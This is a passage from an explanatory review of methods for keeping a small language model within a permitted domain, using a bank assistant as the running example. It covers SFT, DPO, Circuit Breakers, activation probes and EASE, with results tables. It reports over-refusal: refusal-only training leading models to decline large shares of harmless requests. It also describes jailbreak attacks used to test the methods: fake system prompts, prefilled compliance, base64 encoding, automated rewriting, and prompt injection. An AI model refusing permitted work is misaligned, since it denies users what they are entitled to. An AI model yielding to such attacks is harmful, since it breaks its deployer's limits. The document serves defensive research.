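where yₜ is the reply's t-th token. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1. The software then works out how each weight in the LoRA adapter affects the loss and changes it slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

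Yunis and colleagues write the whole objective as

L = L_answer + λ L_refuse

where L_answer is the loss on in-domain requests, L_refuse is the loss on out-of-domain requests, and λ sets how much the refusals count. They used λ = 1, which weights the two equally. Only the replies contribute to the loss. With a small data set, training on the wording of the requests as well could make the model overfit to them.

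The answer loss protects the quality of the answers and also stops the model from refusing everything. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) tested SFT on refusals alone, with six models and five categories of harmful request. Across the 30 combinations, the trained models refused 93 to 100% of harmful requests, but also 18.6 to 99.2% of harmless ones. A model can lower a refusal-only loss by making refusal more likely after any request, because the data contains no answered requests on which this would raise the loss.

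### Direct preference optimisation

SFT gives the model a good reply to each request but no bad one to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses both. Yunis and colleagues built their pairs by swapping the two replies according to the side of the boundary. In the bank's case, the pairs would look like this:

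| Request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| "What is a fund fee?" | An explanation | "I cannot answer that." |
| "Write a poem about autumn." | "I cannot answer that." | A poem |

DPO compares the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref, called the reference model. For a request x with preferred reply y_w and rejected reply y_l, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

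where π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives to the whole reply y, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply has gained more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the trained model may move from the reference, and a larger β keeps it closer.

At the first step, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and, later in training, the log-probability of the refusal has risen by 10 while that of the poem has fallen by 10. The expression inside σ is then 0.1 × (10 + 10) = 2, and the loss is about 0.13. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of each update also depends on this value. In this example, the weight on the pair drops from 0.5 to about 0.12, so training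 concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When they removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The pairs train the model directly against over-refusal, since half of them mark the refusal as the worse reply. A prompt can't provide this contrast. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a small model that had to answer legal questions from supplied documents. When instructed to refuse if the documents were insufficient, the model often refused even when they contained the answer. Without the instruction, it answered almost every question that came with the right documents, but also 79% of those that came with the wrong ones. The instruction seems to have made the model less willing to answer in general, and the study proposes DPO to teach it when the documents are sufficient and when they aren't.

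A weakness of DPO is that it only trains a model to favor one reply over another, without requiring the preferred reply to be good in itself. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. SFT made the refusals more fluent, but adding DPO did not preserve that fluency. It did cut wrongful refusals to 11% of harmless requests, while the model still refused every harmful one.

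### Circuit Breakers

While SFT and DPO work on the text a model produces, Circuit Breakers works on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Zou, Phan and colleagues designed the method to stop harmful output in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), and Yunis and colleagues adapted it to keep a model within its domain.

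Training runs the same text through the original model and through a copy with a LoRA adapter, then compares their representations at chosen layers. There are two losses, one for each side of the boundary:

L_keep = ‖rep_old(q) − rep_new(q)‖²  for in-domain requests

L_break = max(0, cos(rep_old(q), rep_new(q)))  for out-of-domain requests

L_keep is the squared distance between the old and new representations, so it penalises any change to how the model processes a permitted request. In L_break, cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, for example, (4, −3) is at right angles to (3, 4), because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Later layers depend on the original representation to produce a sensible answer, so replacing it with one at right angles breaks the answer. The maximum with 0 makes L_break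 zero once the two are at right angles, so training stops pushing them apart.

Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the representations towards a random direction, but this took more tuning in one version and gave a worse balance between robustness and ability. In their example schedule, the weight on L_break falls from α to α/2 over T training steps, while the weight on L_keep rises from 0 to α/2, where α is a constant. Training therefore starts by disrupting the forbidden material and gradually puts more weight on preserving the rest.

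In the original safety tests, the method reduced Mistral-7B's compliance with plain harmful requests from 57.8% to 4.9%. The model's average compliance across those requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53.

A model trained with Circuit Breakers refuses by producing broken text rather than a polite reply. When Yunis and colleagues asked one of their models for a letter to its younger self, it produced a long run of the words "words" and "TV". They counted this as a refusal, which they detected with a program that looks for repeated patterns. A bank would need a similar program to catch the broken text and send the customer a proper sentence instead.

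The two kinds of training can also be combined. Yunis and colleagues first used SFT to teach the model good answers and the refusal sentence, then applied Circuit Breakers.

### A probe on the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. Yunis and colleagues averaged the representations of a request's tokens at each layer, leaving out the first token because its values are unusually large. They scaled each average to length 1, joined the averages into one list, and trained a two-layer neural network to output "accept" or "reject" from that list. If the probe accepts a request, the language model answers it as usual.

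The probe separates detecting out-of-domain requests from answering in-domain ones. It can neither worsen nor improve an answer, and it adds some computation to every request. It also requires access to the model's activations, which a developer has with a small open model but generally not with a frontier model behind an API.

Delcourt and colleagues tried a simpler probe on two Llama 3.2 models, with one and three billion parameters. They treated science and mathematics questions from MMLU as in-domain and everything else as out-of-domain. The probe, a logistic regression on a weighted sum of one layer's activations, held out-of-domain accuracy to 5% or less, but in-domain accuracy also fell, by 6.5% for the larger model and 18% for the smaller one. They found prompts ineffective. Their fine-tuning, which used a different objective from the SFT above, lowered out-of-domain accuracy by a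 little over 5%.

The 1B and 3B models began with only 33% and 48% accuracy on the in-domain four-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%. For models this weak, differences in accuracy are a rough measure of whether the model has stopped answering. The experiment is mainly useful as a second piece of evidence that small models represent the subject of a request clearly enough for a classifier to detect it.

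### How the methods compared

Yunis and colleagues used three small models: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Granite-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took most of their requests from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks, and grouped them into categories such as sentiment analysis (deciding whether a review is positive), summarisation and story writing. They added mathematical word problems and Alpaca, a set of general requests, such as asking for a recipe.

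The training set contained 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to reject, except in experiments that varied the amount of data. Methods that change the model used LoRA adapters, and every method included the system prompt. The tests used 256 new requests from each category, including categories absent from training. When sentiment analysis was the permitted task, the prompt alone was inadequate on all three models, and the best method varied by model.

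The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B. In one experiment, the model was meant to accept math problems and program execution (working out what a described function would return) and reject six categories of language task. Question answering and Alpaca were unseen kinds of request. The answer score runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Permitted requests declined | Familiar forbidden requests declined | Unseen kinds declined | Answer score |
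|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 16% | 33% | 28% | 0.15 |
| SFT | 0% | 99% | 52% | 0.26 |
| SFT, then Circuit Breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% | 0.27 |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 78% | 0.23 |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% | not given |
| Circuit Breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% | 0.14 |

Any of the training methods was enough to block familiar kinds of forbidden request. On unseen kinds, the model still answered about half of the requests after SFT, compared with 4% after Circuit Breakers.

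Circuit Breakers also refused 16% of permitted requests, the same share as the system prompt alone, because its objective preserves how the original model handles permitted requests, including its mistakes. SFT trains on correct answers and can fix those mistakes, so it cut wrongful refusals to zero and raised the answer score from 0.15 to 0.26.

The two methods combined declined 26% of permitted requests, more than either did alone, although combining them should have kept the advantages of both. Yunis and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. They reused each method's training settings without tuning them for the combination, which may be part of the reason. The harmonic mean of acceptance and refusal on the unseen kinds is 94 for the probe, 90 for Circuit Breakers and 87 for DPO. It is 68 for SFT and 69 for the combination, so the second stage of training gained almost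 nothing in this experiment.

The second experiment reversed the roles, so the model had to accept the six categories of language task and reject mathematics and program execution. The two unseen categories stayed the same.

| Method | Permitted requests declined | Familiar forbidden requests declined | Unseen kinds declined | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% | 0.25 |
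| SFT | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0.46 |
| SFT, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 0.46 |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% | 0.21 |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | not given |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 0.25 |

SFT made the model worse at declining unseen requests than it had been with the prompt alone. Perhaps the model learned to decline only what looked like mathematics or programming and to treat all other text as permitted. Similarly, a bank's assistant trained to decline only poems and recipes might become more likely to help with history homework.

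The probe declined most of the unseen requests in both experiments, but here it also declined almost one in five permitted requests. No method did well on all the measures. In the first experiment, the reported spread around the average for unseen requests was 25 percentage points for SFT and 28 for DPO, so their order is less certain than it appears in the table.

The answer scores are rough. Yunis and colleagues measured accuracy for the classification tasks but used Rouge-L for the others. Rouge-L measures how much of the wording a reply shares, in order, with a reference answer, so a mathematical solution could score well and still end in the wrong number.

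### Variety matters more than volume

Yunis and colleagues also varied the number of forbidden categories in training while keeping the total at 2,048 requests, so adding a category meant fewer examples of each. With sentiment analysis as the permitted task, SFT did poorly when the forbidden examples were all of one kind and much better as the variety grew. Circuit Breakers did better than SFT when variety was low. On other tasks, Circuit Breakers got worse as more categories were added, possibly because it is harder to push many different kinds of request away from their original representations at once.

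They conclude that SFT gives the best results when a developer has diverse examples. Their figures for Mistral-7B only partly support this. The mathematics experiment used six forbidden categories, more than the sentiment tests, yet the model trained with SFT declined only 52% of unseen requests. Variety helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will decline kinds of requests missing from its training data.

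The number of examples mattered less. Most methods worked well with little data, in some cases only 128 examples. DPO improved steadily with more examples, while Circuit Breakers was unstable. Results differed between tasks and were sometimes too noisy to show a trend, so 128 examples can be enough, but that number isn't a recommendation.

*Steering to Say No* (2026) reports fine-tuning models that process both images and text to decline questions outside a chosen scope, using 200 examples. The fine-tuned models declined from 7.5% to 98% of out-of-scope questions, depending on the subject and the model. Activation steering, which adds a correction to a model's internal activations while it runs, did better in 41 of 48 settings. The paper attributes the weakness of fine-tuning to the small amount of data. The models and questions differ from those in the IBM study, but the range shows that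 training on a few hundred examples can be unreliable.

The boundary can also fall within a single category of tasks. In another test, Yunis and colleagues allowed one task, such as summarising news, and forbade the rest of its category, such as summarising other texts. Nearly all the training methods worked when the training data included the forbidden tasks from that category. When it didn't, SFT did poorly, while Circuit Breakers and the probe did better.

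For summarisation, however, with training only on those neighbours, Circuit Breakers did very poorly on requests of entirely different kinds, though DPO did well. So the bank's training data would need to include requests for poems and help with history homework as well as requests for a fund recommendation. The bank's boundary is probably also harder to learn, because the two questions about funds share a format and style, while two summarisation tasks come from different data sets and may differ in both.

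### Size and tuning

Yunis and colleagues tested the effect of size by training Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to accept only sentiment analysis. Larger models generally gave better results, but the training methods behaved much the same way at each size, except for the probe, which did badly on the smaller models. A smaller model has shorter representations, so each number must hold more information, which may make it harder for a simple classifier to extract the subject of a request. In Delcourt and colleagues' experiment, the probe on the 1B model also rejected more permitted questions than the probe on the 3B model did.

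Circuit Breakers was much harder to tune than SFT. A developer has to choose which layers to alter, how strongly and for how long, and the best layers differed between models. A small change in the number of training steps could also change performance sharply. The defaults were 128 steps for Circuit Breakers, 256 for SFT and the probe, and 512 for DPO. DPO improved as the rank of the LoRA adapter increased, most clearly on sentiment analysis, while Circuit Breakers worked best at an intermediate rank.

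Yunis and colleagues chose their settings on one combination of permitted and forbidden tasks and reused them in most of their other experiments, so a poor result elsewhere may reflect the settings as well as the method. Because of this sensitivity to settings, they recommend starting with SFT or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get. For unseen requests, the two tables support the probe more strongly than SFT, provided the developer checks how many legitimate customers the probe turns away.

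### What training changes inside the model

Yunis and colleagues compared each token's representation before and after training, at every layer of Mistral-7B. SFT and DPO changed only the representations near the end of the prompt. Circuit Breakers changed representations throughout the prompt, most clearly for kinds of forbidden request seen in training. The change was smaller for unseen kinds, but still much larger than with SFT or DPO. The model trained with SFT and then Circuit Breakers showed both patterns.

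This is consistent with the training objectives. A LoRA adapter acts on every token, so SFT could in principle change every token's representation. But the SFT loss depends only on the reply, and the model predicts the first word of the reply from the representation of the prompt's last token. Changing "Here is a poem" into "I cannot answer that" may take little more than adjusting that representation. Circuit Breakers defines its loss on the representations themselves, so it trains the model to change them over a much longer stretch of text.

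Yunis and colleagues suggest that this explains why SFT is easier to get around. If the decision to decline depends on a few positions at the end, a user may undo it by changing the tokens there. A model that has changed how it processes the whole request would have fewer such weaknesses. They call the weaknesses left by SFT and DPO "cracks". The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of patterns. A direct test would restore the original representations at the last few positions and check whether the model starts answering again.

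### Adversarial prompts

The researchers tested attacks on Mistral-7B by a user who can write anything in a message but can't alter the system prompt. In one attack, the message contained a second, false system prompt that permitted the forbidden task. Others added an example exchange or a complete permitted exchange before the forbidden request, or ended the message with "Sure, here's a response to your request:". The most elaborate attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, uses another language model to rewrite a request repeatedly and keep the most promising versions. Because it was expensive, the researchers tried it on only ten requests per category.

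The system prompt and SFT performed badly, and DPO also failed often. Circuit Breakers was more robust, with or without SFT before it. The probe was also strong, but it declined more permitted requests and was weaker when a permitted exchange came first. Against the repeated rewriting, the probe did best when the permitted task was sentiment analysis, and DPO beat the combined method when it was summarisation. Yunis and colleagues stress that no method was close to perfect and that their results were less favourable than those of Zou and colleagues on harmful requests.

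One attack encoded the request in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. It got past refusals under every method, but the replies were mostly invalid code or a stock phrase such as "Hello world!", which gave the user no help. In this case, the refusal rate makes a model look less restricted than it is.

These results show that SFT alone can teach a small model the boundary of its domain but may not make that boundary hard to evade. That may be acceptable to a bank worried about customers who stray off topic, but there is more reason to add a probe or take the trouble to tune Circuit Breakers if the concern is people who deliberately try to extract investment advice.

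### Limits of the comparison

The IBM study compares training to a weak form of prompting. Its system prompt had two sentences, one naming the permitted tasks and the other giving the fixed refusal for everything else, and there was no reminder after the user's message. OffTopicEval's results suggest that a fuller prompt would have done better. When Lei and colleagues extended a prompt from one part to eight, the share of disguised requests that Qwen-3 (30B) declined rose from 2.50% to 23.52%.

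The models date from 2023 and 2024, and none was a frontier model. The study shows that training a small model keeps it to its domain better than giving the same model a short prompt, but not whether a trained 7B model does better than a current frontier model with a careful prompt.

Most of the boundaries also separated kinds of task rather than subjects. Summarisation and sentiment analysis usually come with recognisable instructions, but a bank's customers may legitimately ask for a summary, a calculation or an explanation, so the assistant has to recognise whether each request is about banking. Delcourt and colleagues tested boundaries between subjects only in a small experiment with multiple-choice questions.

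### Reasoning only when a request looks like an attack

All the methods so far make the model or its probe decide at once. A model that first writes out what a request is really asking for might recognise more disguised requests, but every reply would take longer, and speed is a main reason for using a small model. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to reason about safety only when a request resembles a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals.

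The training has two phases, both using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the first, a larger "teacher" model receives 10,000 harmful requests with the relevant safety policies, and writes its reasoning and a final reply to each. A guard model removes the examples with harmful replies. The small model then learns to reproduce the reasoning and reply from the request alone, so it doesn't need the policies in its prompt afterwards.

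In trials with a 1.5B student, reasoning models taught better than ordinary models, and a 14B reasoning model taught better than the stronger and much larger DeepSeek-R1. Shi and colleagues think a small model can't follow reasoning that is too complex for it. But a 7B teacher sometimes gave harmful replies, and its students did worse even after the guard model had removed those replies.

After the first phase, the small model reasons about almost everything, including ordinary questions. The second phase corrects this. The researchers gave 10,000 disguised harmful requests to the small model from before the first phase, and selected 1,500 of those it failed to refuse as examples with reasoning. They added 1,000 plainly harmful requests with direct refusals and 1,750 ordinary requests with direct answers. The model learns from this mixture to reason about the kinds of request it previously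 failed to refuse and to reply to the rest immediately.

On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rates were as follows.

| Model | Before training | Direct refusals only | Reasoning on every request | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 42.79% | 23.26% | 11.70% | 6.90% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 46.70% | 18.50% | 11.20% | 5.35% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 32.50% | 12.73% | 11.10% | 3.35% |

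The trained models reasoned through 78 to 81% of these requests, 0.6 to 4.5% of plainly harmful ones and none of the questions in three general tests. On the common-sense test, the 1.5B model's replies averaged 31 tokens, compared with 317 for the version trained to reason every time. Accuracy on the general tests stayed close to the original.

When the researchers picked the reasoning examples at random instead of by the model's own failures, the 1.5B model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 6.9% to 10.2%. Without the second phase, the rate was 6.5%, but replies on the common-sense test averaged 272 tokens. The second phase therefore reduces the compute needed to run the model, with almost no loss of safety.

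The WildJailbreak figures may overstate how well the method works. Shi and colleagues took the 1,500 reasoning examples from that collection's training set, so the test requests resembled those used in training. On another set of jailbreaks, called DAN, the 1.5B model did slightly worse with EASE than with reasoning on every request (3.45% against 2.15%), while the two 3B models did slightly better. The guard model that filtered the training data also scored the results, so any harmful reply it tends to miss could have passed both times. The researchers did not test harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which a model trained this way might refuse too often.

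EASE was built for harmful requests, but a bank could try the same method to keep its assistant to banking. It would collect the disguised requests that its trained assistant wrongly answers, have a larger model explain why each falls outside banking, and train the assistant on those explanations alongside direct answers to ordinary questions. The reasoning might help the assistant recognize a disguised exam question, but it could also lead the assistant to justify answering, as Lei and colleagues suspected of some reasoning models.

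## What training data does a boundary need, and how is over-refusal kept down?

Yunis and colleagues could take most of their training examples from a public collection because their boundaries separated existing kinds of task. No public collection sorts customers' questions by one bank's rules on investment advice, so the bank has to write its own examples. These examples have to teach the assistant which questions to refuse without teaching it to refuse every question that looks similar to them.

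In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila and colleagues built such a data set to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but not factual questions about politics. Like the bank's rule on funds, this boundary falls within a permitted topic.

### Generating the forbidden requests

The researchers generated 40,000 manipulative requests in stages, because a model asked for all of them at once would probably repeat itself. They had a model divide politics into subtopics, list several points someone might want to make about each, and write requests for each point in the voices of different personas. Of the 38 personas, 10 had moderate views and 28 had radical ones. A filter rejected requests too similar to earlier ones on the same point.

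They also gave each request a target length, from two words to more than 15. A model trained on these requests refused more political manipulation at every length than one trained on requests of natural length, and the gap was widest for requests of two to eight words. The two training sets also differed in other ways, but customers do type very short messages, so the bank should include some.

The bank could follow the same steps. It might start with the topic of funds, narrow that to choosing between two funds, decide that the customer wants to be told which to buy, and write the request in the words of a nervous first-time investor or someone about to retire.

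### Refusals written by the model itself

The simplest reply to a forbidden request is one fixed sentence, as in the IBM study. López-Ávila and colleagues instead had Qwen3-8B write its own refusals. They put an instruction to refuse before each request and kept the reply if the guard model, WildGuard, classified it as a refusal. They left the instruction out of the training examples so that the model learned to refuse from the request alone.

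Training on replies in the model's own style should change the model less than training on text from elsewhere. Qwen3-8B can also write out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers cite earlier work in which training on short template refusals damaged a model's reasoning.

The drawback is that the model doesn't always refuse when told to. One attempt per request left 8,009 requests (19.88%) without a usable refusal. A simple pipeline would drop these requests, although they may be the ones on which the model most needs training. The researchers tried again with the same instruction and then with a stronger one, which left 79 requests (0.20%) without a refusal. They also tested a method that uses less compute, in which each failed request is given a general refusal that the model wrote for a different request. This can't work for permitted requests, because each needs its own answer.

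These figures describe the data, and López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that the retries produced a better model than the cheaper repair did. A bank with a fixed refusal sentence would have no gap to fill, since it could attach that sentence to every forbidden request.

### Training on refusals alone

Before training, Qwen3-8B refused 9.47% of requests for political manipulation. After four training passes over the refusals completed by retries, it refused 84.75%. Unsafe replies on three general tests of harmful requests also fell, from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though the training data covered only politics.

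But training also raised the number of safe XSTest questions the model refused from 5 of 250 (2%) to 185 (74%). Much of the apparent gain in general safety is therefore probably due to the model refusing more often in general. *C-ΔΘ* found the same problem with refusal-only training on other models.

The starting figure of 9.47% is a poor guide to what a prompt could do, because the untrained model was tested with no system prompt and so had no instruction to refuse manipulation. While making the training data, the researchers told it to refuse, and it did so about 80% of the time on the first attempt. That figure can't be compared directly with the trained model's 84.75%, because the instruction didn't ask the model to separate forbidden requests from permitted ones. But it suggests that a prompt could have achieved much of the increase in refusals.

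### Permitted examples and boundary pairs

López-Ávila and colleagues made several kinds of permitted example to counter the over-refusal and combined them differently in different experiments.

| Examples | Number | Who wrote the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests, after retries | 40,401 | Qwen3-8B, told to refuse |
| General permitted requests | About 5,000 | Another model in one version, Qwen3-8B in another |
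| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 11,955 | Qwen3-8B |
| Permitted halves of boundary pairs | 4,986 | Qwen3-8B |

The requests that sound dangerous use words such as "attack" in an analysis of an election campaign, or "liquidate" in a question about a company's assets. In one boundary pair, the permitted request is a question about the role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the forbidden one is an instruction to argue that its enforcement was malicious.

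The two sides of the boundary use different losses. For refusals, the researchers used the ordinary SFT loss. For permitted examples, they used a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. At each token of the example, it compares the probabilities that the original model π_ref and the model in training π_θ give to every possible next token v:

KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) = Σᵥ π_ref(v) log [π_ref(v) / π_θ(v)]

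This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the original model would begin its reply to "What is a fund fee?" with "It" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and refusal training has moved both to 50%. The loss is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and training pushes the probabilities back towards 90% and 10%. Switching off the LoRA adapter gives the original model, so the computer doesn't need to hold a second copy.

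XSTest over-refusal was 15.2% when another model wrote the training replies to general permitted requests, and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B wrote its own. With the repaired set of refusals, the rates were 25.2% and 4.4%. Unsafe replies increased modestly. The researchers checked that Qwen3-8B's replies were actual answers but didn't check the other model's, so the check may account for some of the difference.

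Adding the permitted halves of the boundary pairs to the training data had the clearest effect on requests near the boundary. It cut wrong refusals on the held-out pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. With 1,539 requests on each side, the model wrongly refused 443 fewer permitted requests and failed to refuse 64 more forbidden ones. The share of pairs in which the model handled both requests correctly rose from between 59% and 67% to between 84% and 88%.

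Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the deployment. The bank might let the model write 64 more poems to avoid annoying 443 customers, but it probably wouldn't accept 64 more investment recommendations.

### Why a general test of over-refusal isn't enough

The researchers also trained three of the mixtures twice, with a different random seed each time and twelve passes per run. The table shows the average of the two runs as a percentage.

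| Training data | Manipulation refused | Permitted halves of pairs refused | XSTest safe questions refused | Unsafe replies on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | not given | 2.0 | 26.3 |
| Refusals only | 83.6 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Refusals and general requests, answered by Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 31.0 | 3.0 | 20.6 |
| Refusals, general requests answered by another model, and permitted halves of pairs | 74.8 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 19.0 |

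The model trained on the mixture with general requests had an over-refusal rate of only 3% on XSTest, but it still refused nearly a third of the permitted political questions close to the boundary. Permitted training examples far from the boundary reduced over-refusal only for requests that were also far from it. A developer who measured over-refusal only on XSTest would have missed this problem.

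Most of the general safety gain also disappeared once the data included permitted examples. Unsafe replies rose back to about 20%, compared with 26% for the untrained model. The comparison isn't exact, because the refusal-only model used the version of the data with retries and the other two didn't, but this is unlikely to explain such a large change.

A bank shouldn't copy this recipe unchanged. The researchers wanted their model to keep answering general questions, but most general questions are out-of-domain for the bank. Its assistant should decline to explain how to stop a computer program, even though the question is harmless. Refusals tend to spread beyond the training topic, which may even help the bank if the training data includes enough permitted banking examples to keep the assistant from refusing customers' banking questions.

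The experiments also cover only one topic, and nearly all use one model. With a second model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the pairs cut the share of permitted requests refused from 82.0% to 28.7%. Most results come from a single training run. Where the researchers compared two seeds, XSTest over-refusal differed by up to 8 points, so the fall from 15.2% to 5.2% is less certain than the much larger effect of the pairs.

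WildGuard both filtered the training replies and counted the refusals in the tests, so its mistakes could affect both. In the tests, it checked only whether the model refused. One permitted question asks about the constitutional effects of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never happened. A good reply would correct the premise, but a model that invented the consequences would pass. Generated questions for a bank could contain the same kind of error, such as a fee on an account that doesn't exist, so someone who knows the bank's products needs to read the questions. The researchers all work for one company, Multiverse Computing, and had not released their data when they wrote the paper.

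### How many examples, and which ones

A little refusal data helps, but too much causes over-refusal. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) reported this finding, which goes back at least that far. The study fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies, mostly refusals. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 added examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. Scores on general tests did not fall.

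With 2,000 refusals in the training data, however, the main model gave over-cautious replies to more than half of 50 safe questions that looked dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. Refusals made up only about 9% of the data, so the 20,000 ordinary examples were not enough to prevent over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the data had too few harmless questions that looked dangerous, which fits the later results on politics.

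They also found that models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I...?") obeyed harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than models trained to refuse such instructions. The bank should therefore include requests phrased both ways, such as "Which fund should I buy?" and "Pick a fund for me".

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that a small, carefully chosen set of examples can replace a large one. Their data set has 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests that sound harmful. They chose the harmful ones with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features. Some of these features respond to recognisable subjects, such as biological weapons.

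Li and colleagues first looked for features that were active more often on harmful requests than on general ones. If a feature is active in a share p of the requests in a set, its log-odds for that set are log[p / (1 − p)], and its score is the log-odds on harmful requests minus the log-odds on general ones. For example, a feature active in 2% of harmful requests and 0.1% of general ones scores about 3.0, while one active in 60% and 50% scores only 0.4. Ranking by the difference in percentages would have favoured the second feature, although it is a much weaker sign of harm. They kept every feature with a positive score and then repeatedly selected the request that added the most new features per word. When they did not divide by length, the method favoured long requests, and the trained model did worse on short, plainly harmful ones.

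For the harmless half, Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote each request until a guard model flagged it as unsafe or controversial but Gemini judged it harmless. Gemini also wrote the answers. A professional annotator checked 200 of these requests and accepted 91%.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers had first trained on general instructions but not on safety. The figures are percentages averaged over several tests. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the shares handled correctly on each side of the boundary.

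| Training examples | Number | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only, chosen by features | 2,400 | 2.1 | 56.5 | 60.3 |
| Harmful only, random | 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.1 | 64.3 |
| Harmless only | 2,400 | 27.4 | 18.1 | 77.0 |
| Both, chosen or rewritten as above | 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 82.3 |
| WildJailbreak, which contains both | 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 79.4 |

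The small mixed set slightly outperformed one a hundred times larger. The harmless half seems to account for much of the gain. When the training data contained only harmful requests, carefully selected ones produced a slightly worse overall balance than a random sample from the same source. But in a separate test with 1,200 harmful requests, selection reduced unsafe replies on most measures.

The ranking also depends on which harmless questions the test contains. On XSTest, the model trained on the small set refused 34.8% of safe questions, against 6.4% for the one trained on WildJailbreak. On FalseReject, a test whose method inspired the rewriting procedure, the model trained on the small set refused 10.5%, against 48.7% for the other. So the bank can't assume that training on one kind of tricky question will keep the model from refusing other kinds.

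A bank could still use the procedure. It could rewrite permitted questions until its trained assistant wrongly refuses them, have an employee confirm that the rewritten questions are still permitted, and add them with proper answers to the next round of training.

The IBM study found that variety among the forbidden examples also matters, and *Know Thy Enemy* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to plan it. The researchers trained models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a user's message or in a document the model reads. They used injected instructions from inside and outside the system prompt's domain, and each group included both related and unrelated topics. Requests close to the permitted task are meant to teach the model exactly where the limit is, while distant ones add variety. For the bank, a request for a fund recommendation is close,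 a school essay on the history of banking is further away, and the poem is further still.

Across four models with seven or eight billion parameters, the trained models resisted 92.5% of attempts to divert them from their task. Training also taught the models to list each instruction and reason about whether it broke the system prompt, so this figure doesn't show how much the choice of examples contributed. Chang and colleagues also included examples without an attack to prevent over-refusal.

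### What should the assistant say when it declines?

So far, the reply to a forbidden request has mostly been a plain refusal. A refusal is easy to write and easy for a program to detect, and it leaves little room for mistakes. But it does not help a customer who asked which fund to buy and would have welcomed an explanation of how to compare funds.

For this reason, OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 to judge the content of the reply instead of classifying the request as acceptable or not (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). The paper's example is a question about the current and battery needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge. An earlier model, o3, answered in full when the question was worded neutrally, but refused when a more suspicious wording asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the figures but pointed the user to safety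 standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draw up a checklist of questions for the supplier.

The training begins with supervised examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the reply is and s is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant which fund to buy. A recommendation might be very helpful (h = 0.9), but it breaks the rule (s = 0), so it earns nothing. A flat refusal keeps the rule (s = 1) but helps little (h = 0.1), so it earns 0.1. An explanation of how to compare fees and risk, with s = 1 and h = 0.6, earns 0.6. Because the reward multiplies the two values, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a clear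 breach.

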